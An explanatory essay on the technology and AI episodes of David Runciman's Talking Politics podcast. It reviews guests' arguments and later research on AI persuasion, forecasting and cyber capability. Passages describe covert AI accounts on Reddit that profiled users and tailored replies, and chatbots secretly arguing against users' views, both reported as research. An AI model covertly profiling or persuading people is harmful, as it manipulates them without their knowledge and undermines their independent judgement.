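# David Runciman's Talking Politics podcast on AI, technology and democracy, 2016–2022

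## What was Talking Politics, and how much of it was about AI?

Talking Politics was a weekly British podcast that ran from 22 September 2016 to 3 March 2022. David Runciman, then Professor of Politics at the University of Cambridge, hosted it in partnership with the *London Review of Books*, a literary and political magazine. Helen Thompson, Cambridge's Professor of Political Economy, was his regular co-host, and Catherine Carr was the producer. Most episodes covered the news, including Brexit, British and American elections, the euro and the pandemic. A minority were about what computers and technology companies were doing to democracy, and a handful of those discussed artificial intelligence (AI) itself. Runciman returned to the subject in his book *The Handover* (2023), in which he argued that states and corporations are also artificial agents, meaning things people have made that can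 take decisions and act.

### From election special to weekly programme

Talking Politics grew out of a podcast about the 2015 British general election, which Runciman began on 13 February that year. It had one guest interview a week and a panel of Cambridge colleagues who discussed events. It returned in January 2016 to cover the American primaries and the Brexit referendum.

Long-range dangers came up in the second episode, on 18 February 2015, when the guest was Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Rees was a member of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. According to CRASSH (2015), the university's humanities research centre, he gave humanity only a 50% chance of getting through the century without a serious global "setback". Runciman, a political scientist, asked how politicians with short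 horizons can deal with long-term problems, and whether scientists ought to have more power. A fortnight later he interviewed John Naughton, a historian of the internet and technology columnist for the *Observer*, about Facebook and surveillance.

The first episode of Talking Politics proper was about technology. The guest was Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Homo Deus*, and the discussion was about what remains of democracy if Facebook can predict a vote better than the voter can. A week later the podcast covered the first Trump–Clinton debate, and for most of the next five and a half years it focused on politics of that kind.

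A normal episode lasted 40 to 50 minutes. Runciman and Thompson talked alone or with guests, many of them from their own department. The podcast also included live recordings, lectures by Runciman and, from July 2018, shorter "guides" to subjects that the regulars often mentioned but never explained in detail. In April 2020 Runciman started a companion series, *History of Ideas*, in which he spoke alone about one writer at a time, beginning with Thomas Hobbes on the state.

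In the last episode, *Finale*, Runciman, Thompson and Carr (2022) looked back on six years of politics as war began in Ukraine. Talking Politics ended about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody on it discussed AI with that product in mind. Runciman launched a new podcast, *Past Present Future*, in April 2023, and Thompson launched hers, *These Times*, with the journalist Tom McTague the following month.

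### The audience

The fullest audience figures are in *Talking Politics*, a five-page case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. This national exercise grades British university research and helps decide who gets public money for it. The grade depends partly on the research's effect outside universities, so Cambridge was making its own case when it called the podcast "one of the most important and effective vehicles in Britain" for public understanding of politics.

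By the end of 2020 the podcast had passed 20.6 million listens, from more than 155 countries. Monthly listens rose from 131,148 in 2017 to 768,393 in 2020, an increase of 486%, though the university described it as more than 500%. Both monthly figures come from Acast, the podcast's distribution platform, in a spreadsheet that Cambridge offered on request. A loyal listener could account for fifty or more listens a year, so the total gives little idea of how many people were listening.

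In 2020, 50.9% of the audience was in the United Kingdom, 16.3% in the United States and 6.5% in Australia. Four of the ten most popular episodes date from September 2019, when Boris Johnson suspended Parliament and the Supreme Court ruled against him, so the constitutional dispute evidently drew listeners. In a June 2019 survey sent only to teachers who already listened, 115 of the 123 who answered the question said they used the podcast to improve their own grasp of politics.

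Cambridge's account of the podcast's purpose covers Brexit, energy, finance and the troubles of democracy, but not AI. The closest topic it mentions is political representation in the digital age, the subject of a three-part series Runciman made for BBC Radio 4 in 2019.

### The technology episodes

Talking Politics released 25 episodes whose descriptions centre on digital technology, the companies that sell it or the risks it carries. Of these, 21 came out between the podcast's launch and 31 January 2020, the day Britain left the European Union, and four came out later. By comparison, the University of Cambridge counted over 40 episodes on Brexit between the run-up to the 2016 referendum and Britain's departure. The last episode, *Finale*, is number 345 on the podcast's website, so the 25 technology episodes make up about 7% of the total. The share is approximate, partly because the numbering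 is inconsistent. Number 325 is a July 2021 question-and-answer session on the website but a December 2021 episode about the revolutions of 1848 in the feed.

AI had a much smaller share. The words "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" appear in six of the 25 descriptions. Only one episode, a guide to machine learning, was entirely about the technology. Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Carr (2018) posted the 24-minute episode, *Talking Politics Guide to ... Machine Learning*, on 16 August, with tags including "Artificial Intelligence" and "Cambridge Analytica".

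The dates below come from the feed of Runciman and Carr, and most of the episode numbers are on the podcast's website, on pages such as Talking Politics' *Re-Engineering Humanity* and Talking Politics' *Democracy for Sale*. An asterisk marks a number inferred from the numbered episodes before and after it. A dash marks an episode whose number is unclear from the sequence.

| No. | Date | Episode and guest | Question |
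|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 Sep 2016 | Yuval Noah Harari, historian | What is left for democracy if Facebook can predict your vote? |
| 17* | 5 Jan 2017 | John Naughton, technology columnist | Does the online world favour the right? |
| 30* | 6 Apr 2017 | *Power in the Digital Age*: speakers at a Cambridge event | How do smart machines change the basis of politics? |
| 41* | 27 May 2017 | Tim O'Reilly, technology publisher | Can politics keep pace with innovation? |
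| 52* | 3 Aug 2017 | *The Nine Dots Winner*: James Williams, formerly of Google | What does it mean to live in an economy built on attention? |
| 59 | 14 Sep 2017 | *Pax Technica*: Philip Howard, Oxford Internet Institute, with Naughton | Has the digital revolution been good or bad for democracy? |
| 76 | 11 Jan 2018 | *Reformation Then and Now*: Naughton | How does today's upheaval compare with the one that followed printing? |
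| 87 | 29 Mar 2018 | *Facebook vs the World*: Naughton and Jennifer Cobbe | What is Facebook doing to people, and can anything stop it? |
| 91 | 26 Apr 2018 | James Williams | How can people resist the pull of the phone? |
| 110 | 16 Aug 2018 | Guide to machine learning: Cobbe | Can machines think for themselves? |
| 119* | 11 Oct 2018 | *Democracy Hacked*: Alan Rusbridger and Martin Moore | Why have elections been so easy to hack? |
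| 133 | 27 Dec 2018 | Guide to Facebook: Naughton | How did Facebook get its power, and can people take some back? |
| 134 | 30 Dec 2018 | Guide to human rights in the digital age: Ella McPherson | Is it now easier or harder to hold abusers to account? |
| 137* | 10 Jan 2019 | Guide to existential risk: Martin Rees | Where does the greatest danger lie: biology, climate, nuclear war or AI? |
| 144 | 14 Feb 2019 | *The Nightmare of Surveillance Capitalism*: Shoshana Zuboff, with Naughton | Is the real problem technology or capitalism? |
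| 158* | 25 Apr 2019 | Paul Mason, writer | How should people defend the human being in a digital age? |
| 171 | 4 Jul 2019 | *Libra*: Naughton | Why does Facebook want a currency? |
| 189 | 22 Sep 2019 | *Re-Engineering Humanity*: Brett Frischmann | Do smart machines make people more like machines? |
| 202 | 24 Nov 2019 | *Tech Election*, part 1: Rana Foroohar and Carl Frey | Has automation fed populism, and is China ahead in AI? |
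| 203 | 28 Nov 2019 | *Tech Election*, part 2: Charles Arthur and Cobbe | Do online platforms sway a general election? |
| – | 19 Jan 2020 | Azeem Azhar, technology entrepreneur | What will shape politics and technology by 2030? |
| – | 23 Jul 2020 | *Revisiting Yuval Harari* | How do the questions of 2016 look four years on? |
| – | 17 Sep 2020 | Jill Lepore, historian | Who first used computers to try to manipulate voters? |
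| 282 | 22 Oct 2020 | *Democracy for Sale*: Peter Geoghegan and Cobbe | Who has the power to take on Facebook? |
| 338 | 27 Jan 2022 | *The Next Big Thing*: Naughton | Which new technologies are real and which are hype? |

Fourteen of the 25 date from 2018 and 2019. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, when newspapers reported that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Runciman, Naughton and Cobbe (2018) discussed it that month in *Facebook Vs The World*. No episode in 2021 was about technology, but the subject came up in other conversations, such as an April interview with the film-maker Adam Curtis about alienation and a December recording that touched on Mark Zuckerberg's plans for a virtual world, the metaverse. The table omits other brief mentions, such as when the statistician David Spiegelhalter was asked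 in March 2020 whether intelligent machines would ever forecast better than people.

The circle of guests was small, and Naughton, Cobbe or both appeared in eleven of the 25 episodes. Naughton took part in eight, once as the interviewer, and Cobbe, who worked at Cambridge's Trust and Technology Initiative, in four. The other guests were mostly historians, journalists and social scientists, with a few people from the technology business. None of the named guests built AI systems for a living. Runciman was largely responsible for this thread of the podcast, and Thompson is named in the descriptions of only two of the episodes, the one on the Reformation and the one with Paul Mason.

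### Runciman's research posts

Runciman had been following the subject at work for some time. CRASSH's *David Runciman* lists him as director of two research projects there, Technology and Democracy (2014–2017) and Conspiracy and Democracy (2013–2018). The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *David Runciman* lists him as co-director of the first. Minderoo is another Cambridge centre, and he once sat on its board. He was also head of the politics department for much of the same period, and in February 2015 he gave his inaugural lecture as professor, "Political Theory and Real Politics in the Age of the Internet".

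The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded the second project, Conspiracy and Democracy. It has also funded the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre based in Cambridge. The two are separate, though the shared name causes confusion, and the department's profile, the University of Cambridge's *Professor David Runciman*, lists no post at the AI centre. Runciman founded a different centre, the Centre for the Future of Democracy, which is part of Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy. His field is the history of political thought and theories of the state, and the profile lists technology's role in democratic politics among his research interests.

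James Williams appeared twice because he had won the $100,000 Nine Dots Prize with an essay on whether digital technologies were making politics impossible. Runciman is on the prize's board (Nine Dots Prize, *Professor David Runciman*), which helps to explain why Williams was a guest but does not count against Williams's argument.

### What survives in writing

The written record of what was argued in these episodes is thinner than the recordings. In the feed, most of the earlier technology episodes have only a paragraph of description. From December 2018, many episodes came with Talking Points, a summary of the conversation in short statements. Much of what follows about the later episodes rests on these summaries, though most of the statements in them are not attributed to a speaker.

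As is typical, the Talking Points for the guide to Facebook don't say who made the claim that advertisers, not users, are Facebook's real customers. The view is probably Naughton's, since he was answering Runciman's questions, but the wording may belong to whoever wrote the summary. Talking Points occasionally name the speaker, as in a February 2022 entry on Boris Johnson, which records that "Helen thinks that it is a politics of chaos", but those for the technology episodes seldom do.

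*The Next Big Thing*, from January 2022, is harder still to interpret. The summary on Talking Politics contains the general view that autocracy cannot work because rulers never have good enough information, followed by the question of whether technology has made it possible to escape "the autocrat's trap". It isn't clear whether Runciman put that question to Naughton or Naughton raised it himself, or whether either of them thought the answer was yes. A Talking Point is weak evidence of who believed what, though it is good evidence that the subject came up.

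The 2015 election series left a better record. The University of Cambridge published a transcript of Naughton's first interview, *John Naughton on Facebook in Politics, Edward Snowden, & Surveillance*. It names the speakers, so one can quote Naughton directly as saying that "the Internet seems to be missing; full stop" from the British campaign.

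## Did the guests expect machines to outthink or endanger people?

Yuval Noah Harari expected machines to know people better than they know themselves. Of the other guests who took up the question, Brett Frischmann worried that smart devices were making people more like machines, and Martin Rees expected human stupidity to cause more trouble than artificial intelligence for decades. Harari made his prediction first, in a September 2016 episode on consciousness, intelligence and Donald Trump (Carr, 2016, *Yuval Noah Harari*).

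### Harari's argument about voters

The argument, which Harari also made in *Homo Deus*, has five steps:

1. Intelligence is separable from consciousness. A machine can solve problems without feeling anything.
2. Human beings are bundles of biochemical mechanisms, and so are their feelings and choices.
3. An algorithm with enough data could therefore know a voter's feelings better than the voter does.
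4. Elections draw their authority from the belief that voters know their own feelings best, so they would lose it.
5. Machines that outperform people may leave many of them with no economic or political value, as a "useless class".

The first step has held up well. AI systems can now beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and roughly match professional forecasters. Their developers didn't have to settle whether the systems are conscious before building them.

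The second step supports Harari's argument less than it seems to. Most scientists would agree that brains work by physical processes, but so does the weather, and no forecaster can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. Predicting a vote takes the right measurements as well as the right theory, and a record of someone's clicks may be a poor measure of what they think or feel.

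For the third step, Harari relied in *Homo Deus* on a 2015 experiment by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. Their computer model used people's Facebook "likes" to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire, and with about 300 likes it was more accurate than a husband or wife. But the volunteers' own answers were the standard of accuracy, so this comparison could not show that the model was more accurate than the volunteers themselves. The model's personality scores did predict some facts about the volunteers' lives better than the questionnaire scores did, which is better evidence for Harari, though a personality questionnaire is only an indirect way to find out how someone will vote.

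### Persuading voters and knowing them

AI systems have since become very good at changing political opinions, which can look like proof that Harari was right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Compared with a control group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

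The AI systems' advantage came mostly from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across the experimental groups, the number of claims correlated strongly with persuasion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

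None of this requires an AI system to know the person it is talking to. A system can shift average opinion by giving everybody the same arguments, even if it can't predict who will change their mind. Prediction requires telling people apart, which a system could do perfectly without persuading anyone. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages changed attitudes, but found no evidence that tailoring them to the individual worked much better than a single generic message. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that AI influence works through large amounts of plausible information and doesn't depend on psychological profiling.

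Some systems do try to profile people. *How Far Did They Go? (2026)* analyses an experiment on Reddit in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. The accounts inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and tailored their replies accordingly. This is closer to what Harari had in mind, although an attentive stranger could make similar guesses from the same posts.

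Plenty of evidence shows that AI can persuade people who take the time to engage with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more.

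*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. This is the closer test of Harari's fear, because the covert chatbot argued against a view the researchers had already recorded and had two months to change it. The test is incomplete, though, because the topic may not have come up often.

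The AI systems' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the impressive experimental results have not carried over to the real world at all.

Even successful persuasion doesn't necessarily make elections pointless. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A voter who changes sides after hearing a good argument is doing what democracies expect of voters. But participants in the debating experiments mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and it's hard to inspect a reason without knowing whether it's true.

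Better algorithms would not fix the problem with Harari's fourth step, which is that elections do more than measure what people want. They also let people remove a government and give the losers a reason to accept the result, which even a perfect prediction would not do. Anyone who knows how their neighbour voted last time can often guess the next vote, but the neighbour still gets to cast it. The fifth step, the useless class, depends on what automation does to jobs, which Runciman discussed with Carl Frey in 2019.

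### Runciman's second look in 2020

Runciman returned to the interview in July 2020, in an episode that Talking Politics introduced as a reflection on how the questions Harari raised had changed over four years. These included the power of technology companies and the vulnerability of democracy. According to the Talking Points, machine intelligence had not advanced hugely in that time.

That was a poor but understandable judgement about the research. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its 2019 predecessor had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, and people asked to tell its short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nothing available when Harari came on the podcast could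 do this. But OpenAI at first gave only a limited number of users access, so few listeners could have tried it.

The change since then has been much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier AI systems could not match professional debaters, but the models they tested in 2025 and 2026 beat world champions. Language models can also solve important open problems in mathematics. This persuaded de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, to give up his doubts that they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

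### Thinking machines and machine-like people

Jennifer Cobbe's episode in August 2018 was about whether machines can think for themselves and what that means for politics. Carr posted the question without Cobbe's answer. The answer depends on what "for themselves" means. A machine-learning system finds its own rules in the data, so in one sense it already thinks for itself. It would be more independent if it also chose its own goals, but a person normally sets the task, even for AI agents that can now plan and carry out long tasks without help. Finding its own rules is enough to cause political trouble, because an official who relies on a rule that nobody wrote may be unable to explain a decision to the person it affects.

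In his September 2019 episode, Frischmann, an American law professor, asked instead what devices were doing to the people who used them. Talking Politics gave satellite navigation, fitness trackers and Amazon's Alexa as examples. He had written *Re-Engineering Humanity* with the philosopher Evan Selinger. They argue, according to New Books Network's *Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, "Re-Engineering Humanity" (Cambridge UP, 2018)*, that designing a programmable world goes together with engineering predictable and programmable people. One of their examples is electronic contracts. People who meet a long contract on every website soon learn to click "I agree" without reading.

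If Frischmann and Selinger are right, Harari's algorithm wouldn't need to be as sophisticated as he supposed, because people's surroundings would already have made them more predictable.

Some recent evidence suggests that people behave differently with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. Participants who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought AI had a fixed position, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. The experiments measured behaviour within one conversation about a minor matter, while Frischmann's claim is about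 lasting habits. But democracies need people to argue back, so it would matter if that habit weakened.

Paul Mason, the left-wing writer who came on in April 2019 to discuss his book *Clear Bright Future*, objected to the whole comparison between people and machines. According to the Talking Points, modern science often likens reality to a computer, even though people created computers. This is a weak reply to Harari's second step, because people also invented pumps, and the heart is still a pump. Mason's political conclusion that civil society needs a say in how AI develops doesn't depend on this argument.

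### Rees on the dangers

The Talking Points for *Talking Politics Guide to ... Existential Risk*, Runciman and Carr's January 2019 interview with Rees, list climate change, biology, nuclear weapons and AI without ranking them, but AI is the least urgent as they describe it. Machine learning had "not yet reached the level of existential risk", and the chief concern in the coming decades would be "real stupidity, not artificial intelligence". Rees was more worried about biological attacks and accidents, which were becoming more likely as the technology improved. A year before the Covid-19 pandemic, he warned that overwhelmed hospitals could lead to a breakdown of society. He thought the chance of total catastrophe from climate change was too large to ignore, and that a regional nuclear exchange had become more likely since the Cold War and a global one less likely.

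Rees used "existential risk" loosely, to include any severe global setback to civilisation. In 2019, he didn't think machine learning could cause even that, which is more reassuring than if he had ruled out only existential risk in the strict sense. He described himself as a technical optimist and a political pessimist.

Rees made one exception for the nearer future, saying that AI could make certain kinds of cyber-attack much worse. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so capable at hacking that it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the model with earlier ones on about fifteen tests, which mostly measured how well a model could write exploits, code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of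 the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The researchers give an AI agent an objective on an artificial network, and the agent has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it.

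The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the model's results.

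Rees was right about what AI would be able to do. How much worse attacks become depends partly on the defenders, who can use the same models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had taken under three weeks to do the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weak points. Epoch AI concluded that if models like Mythos became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

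### Can machines see the future?

David Spiegelhalter's March 2020 episode was about superforecasters, people who repeatedly beat others at predicting events. The episode description doesn't include his answer on whether machines would ever outdo them, but there is now a good deal of evidence on that question.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap was far too small to show that either team was better, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than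 the team of the best bots, scoring −12.08.

Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On 20 August 2026, a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville. AFP reported that AI systems finished in the top two places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a separate test in July.

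Both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. De Neufville, who believed in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and now thinks they are close, works with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, takes the opposite view in *Not So Fast*. It has not found AI equal to them in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' lead "by a large margin" in Metaculus's contests, which was a fair description of mid-2025 but does not fit either 2026 result.

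Good Judgment has a stronger point about the questions, which are all short-term. A bot can prove itself on events settled within a few months, but that is much less help in judging whether it could forecast what will happen to people over decades, as Harari and Rees were doing.

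## Who did the podcast think controlled the technology?

In 2018 the podcast's speakers mainly suspected Facebook of controlling the technology. In February 2019 Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argued that the problem went beyond any one company, because others were copying Google's way of making money. Later guests discussed whether elected politicians could control the technology companies, and whether data was making China's rulers stronger.

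### Facebook and the fight for attention

John Naughton was already worried about Facebook in March 2015, when Runciman interviewed him for the election series. According to the University of Cambridge transcript, he described an experiment in which Facebook showed some American users an "I Voted" button with pictures of friends who had clicked it. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reported that people who saw their friends' faces were about 0.4% more likely to vote than people who saw no message, and estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes. Naughton thought such a small effect could still matter in close British seats. When Runciman objected that it was hardly democratic to experiment on voters without their knowledge, Naughton replied that "democracy is an optional extra with social media".

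Naughton was at least as worried about governments as about companies. Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 how much data the American and British intelligence agencies were collecting, and Naughton called Britain's supervision of its agencies "oversight theatre". He wanted independent overseers with as much technical skill as the agencies. By 2018 the podcast's discussions of technology were mostly about companies.

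After the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, Runciman and colleagues discussed the difference between a scandal and a crisis. For Facebook it was a scandal. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019, but people kept using it and Mark Zuckerberg kept control. His special shares give him most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. The Talking Points for the podcast's guide to Facebook describe the company as an extension of Zuckerberg's personality. According to them, no competitor was likely to beat Facebook, because the barrier to entry had become too high.

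TikTok overcame the barrier. In February 2022 Facebook reported its first fall in daily users, and Zuckerberg talked about competition from TikTok. In November 2025 an American judge rejected the government's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had an illegal monopoly, partly because Meta faced competition from TikTok. But TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was already rich enough to spend heavily on advertising, which most new companies can't do.

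James Williams, formerly of Google, blamed a whole industry. In April 2018 Talking Politics asked him what the competition for people's attention was doing to their well-being and their politics. In his book *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams compares apps to a satnav that keeps taking its owner to the wrong place. People would throw out the satnav, but they keep the apps, which companies design to hold their attention regardless of what they meant to do. He worried more that constant distraction would leave people unable to work out what they want, as individuals or as citizens.

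Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested part of this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day and made people slightly happier and less politically polarised. But it also left them knowing less about the news, which complicates the view that less Facebook makes better citizens.

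### Zuboff on data and influence

Zuboff offered an explanation of why companies wanted so much of people's time. She came on with Naughton to discuss her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, whose title is her name for business that collects data on people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it. In an article from the previous month, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) describes how a company gets from data to influence:

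1. People leave traces when they use a service. Google at first treated its search logs as waste, then used them to improve its search engine.
2. The company finds another use for the data. After the dot-com crash, Google's investors wanted revenue, so it began using the logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls data beyond what the service needs "behavioural surplus".
3. Software turns the surplus into predictions, such as who will click on an advertisement. Advertisers pay for them. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.
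4. Better predictions need more data of more kinds. Companies therefore start collecting it from homes, cars and bodies, and later from voices and facial expressions.
5. The surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. The makers of the game Pokémon Go, which began inside Google, steered players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for visitors.

The evidence is weaker for the later items on the list. Google's financial accounts show that predictions sell, but much of the evidence that the technology can influence people comes from people in the business describing what their products can do. Zuboff quotes a drugstore chain's data scientist, who said the technology could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people".

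She also cites Facebook's experiment on emotions, which Naughton had mentioned in 2015. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported it in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014). Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Among those who saw fewer cheerful posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about a tenth of a percentage point lower. The experiment strongly suggests that Facebook was willing to manipulate its users in secret, but such a small effect is weak evidence that it could do so effectively.

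Zuboff called this power "instrumentarian" and thought it a mistake to call it totalitarian. Totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted to control what people believed. Instrumentarian power works by changing behaviour, and the companies that hold it don't care what people believe as long as they do what the paying customer wants. She worried that people watching for Big Brother would miss it. The distinction is useful, but it describes what the companies want, and a government that wants something else can buy or demand the same data. Snowden's documents had already shown American agencies collecting it from Google and Facebook.

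The episode also discussed whether the real problem was technology or capitalism. In the article, Zuboff argues that it is capitalism: "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." Her example is Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, who explained in 2009 that search engines keep people's information for some time. Zuboff argues that nothing about a search engine requires this, and that Google kept the information because it was valuable. If she is right, a legislature could ban the business practice without restricting the technology.

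### The case against Zuboff

Rob Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, accepts that "surveillance capitalism" names something real but thinks Zuboff's economics is muddled. Because data isn't used up, the same record of a search can improve the search engine and sell an advertisement, so useful data can't be separated from surplus. Zuboff could reply that the distinction depends on the purpose, but then "surplus" just means data used in a way she dislikes.

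Lucas also doubts that surveillance capitalism could take over the whole economy. Google and Facebook earn nearly all their money from advertising, so their growth is limited by what other companies can afford to spend on it. Nor could they guarantee sales to every advertiser, because shoppers have limited money and each guaranteed sale would leave less for the others. They also couldn't guarantee the same vote to two rival campaigns.

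Other critics thought Zuboff had paid too little attention to capitalism. Evgeny Morozov made that complaint in the subtitle of his review for *The Baffler*, *Capitalism's New Clothes*, which Climateer Investing (2019) reposted in part. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow wrote a short book in reply to Zuboff's, and Boing Boing (2020) published his summary. He argues that the big technology companies are dangerous because they are monopolies, and that their power to brainwash people is mostly a sales pitch. In an interview listed on Podchaser, he gives the example of advertising cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders, which reaches people who might buy one without necessarily changing anybody's mind.

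Doctorow is probably right about persuasion, given how little Argyle and colleagues gained by tailoring political messages to individuals. But Zuboff had already answered the argument about monopoly in her book, where she wrote that breaking up Google or Facebook might only produce several smaller companies doing the same thing. That is a strong reply if the worry is privacy, but smaller companies would still be an improvement if the worry is power, because none of them could reach most of the electorate alone. In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) thinks that both Doctorow and Zuboff have identified a real problem.

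Zuboff discussed ChatGPT in a later interview for the Harvard Kennedy School. The companies behind the best-known chatbots fit her theory less well than Google does. OpenAI and Anthropic have made most of their money from people and businesses that pay to use their models, so they have an ordinary reason to keep users happy. But they receive more intimate information than a search engine did, and could change how they use it.

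### Companies that write their own rules

By the British general election of December 2019, the companies were making rules for political advertising. Runciman discussed them in the second part of *Tech Election* with Charles Arthur, a former technology editor of the *Guardian*, and Jennifer Cobbe. In a passage printed in the London Review of Books' *Talking Politics 203*, Cobbe complained that the platforms "want to be able to set their own rules" rather than follow rules from outside. Facebook was asking people to trust it. Google had promised to remove demonstrably false claims, but Cobbe doubted it could. Twitter planned to ban political advertisements, but she didn't think it could tell which ones were political. An oil company's advertisement about climate change, for instance, could count as political or not.

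Her objection has held up well, because the companies have since changed their policies. Twitter relaxed its ban in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it, and Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. Voters had no say in these decisions, whether they liked them or not. Outside rules have had odd results too. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union after it passed a law regulating them.

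### Robots, votes and jobs

The first part of *Tech Election* was recorded live at the Bristol Festival of Economics on 21 November 2019. Bristol Ideas' *Festival of Economics 2019 Brochure* (2019) advertised a lecture afterwards by Carl Frey, an Oxford economic historian, on his book *The Technology Trap*. Frey also joined Runciman's panel, with Rana Foroohar, a *Financial Times* columnist, and Diane Coyle, the economist who founded the festival. They discussed whether automation had contributed to populism.

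Frey had evidence that automation had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 election. *Political Machinery* (2018), which he wrote with Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, estimates how exposed each American local labour market was to industrial robots, based on its mix of industries and the growth of robots in each industry. It then compares exposure with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016. It finds that Trump did better where exposure was higher, even after accounting for other differences between areas. The paper estimates that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

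The link between robots and votes is more convincing than the claim about who would have won. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost anything that helped him could have decided the result. David Autor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Chinese imports in *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure on the 2016 Presidential Election* (2017). The robot study also compares places, so it can't show whether the people who lost work to robots were the ones who changed their votes.

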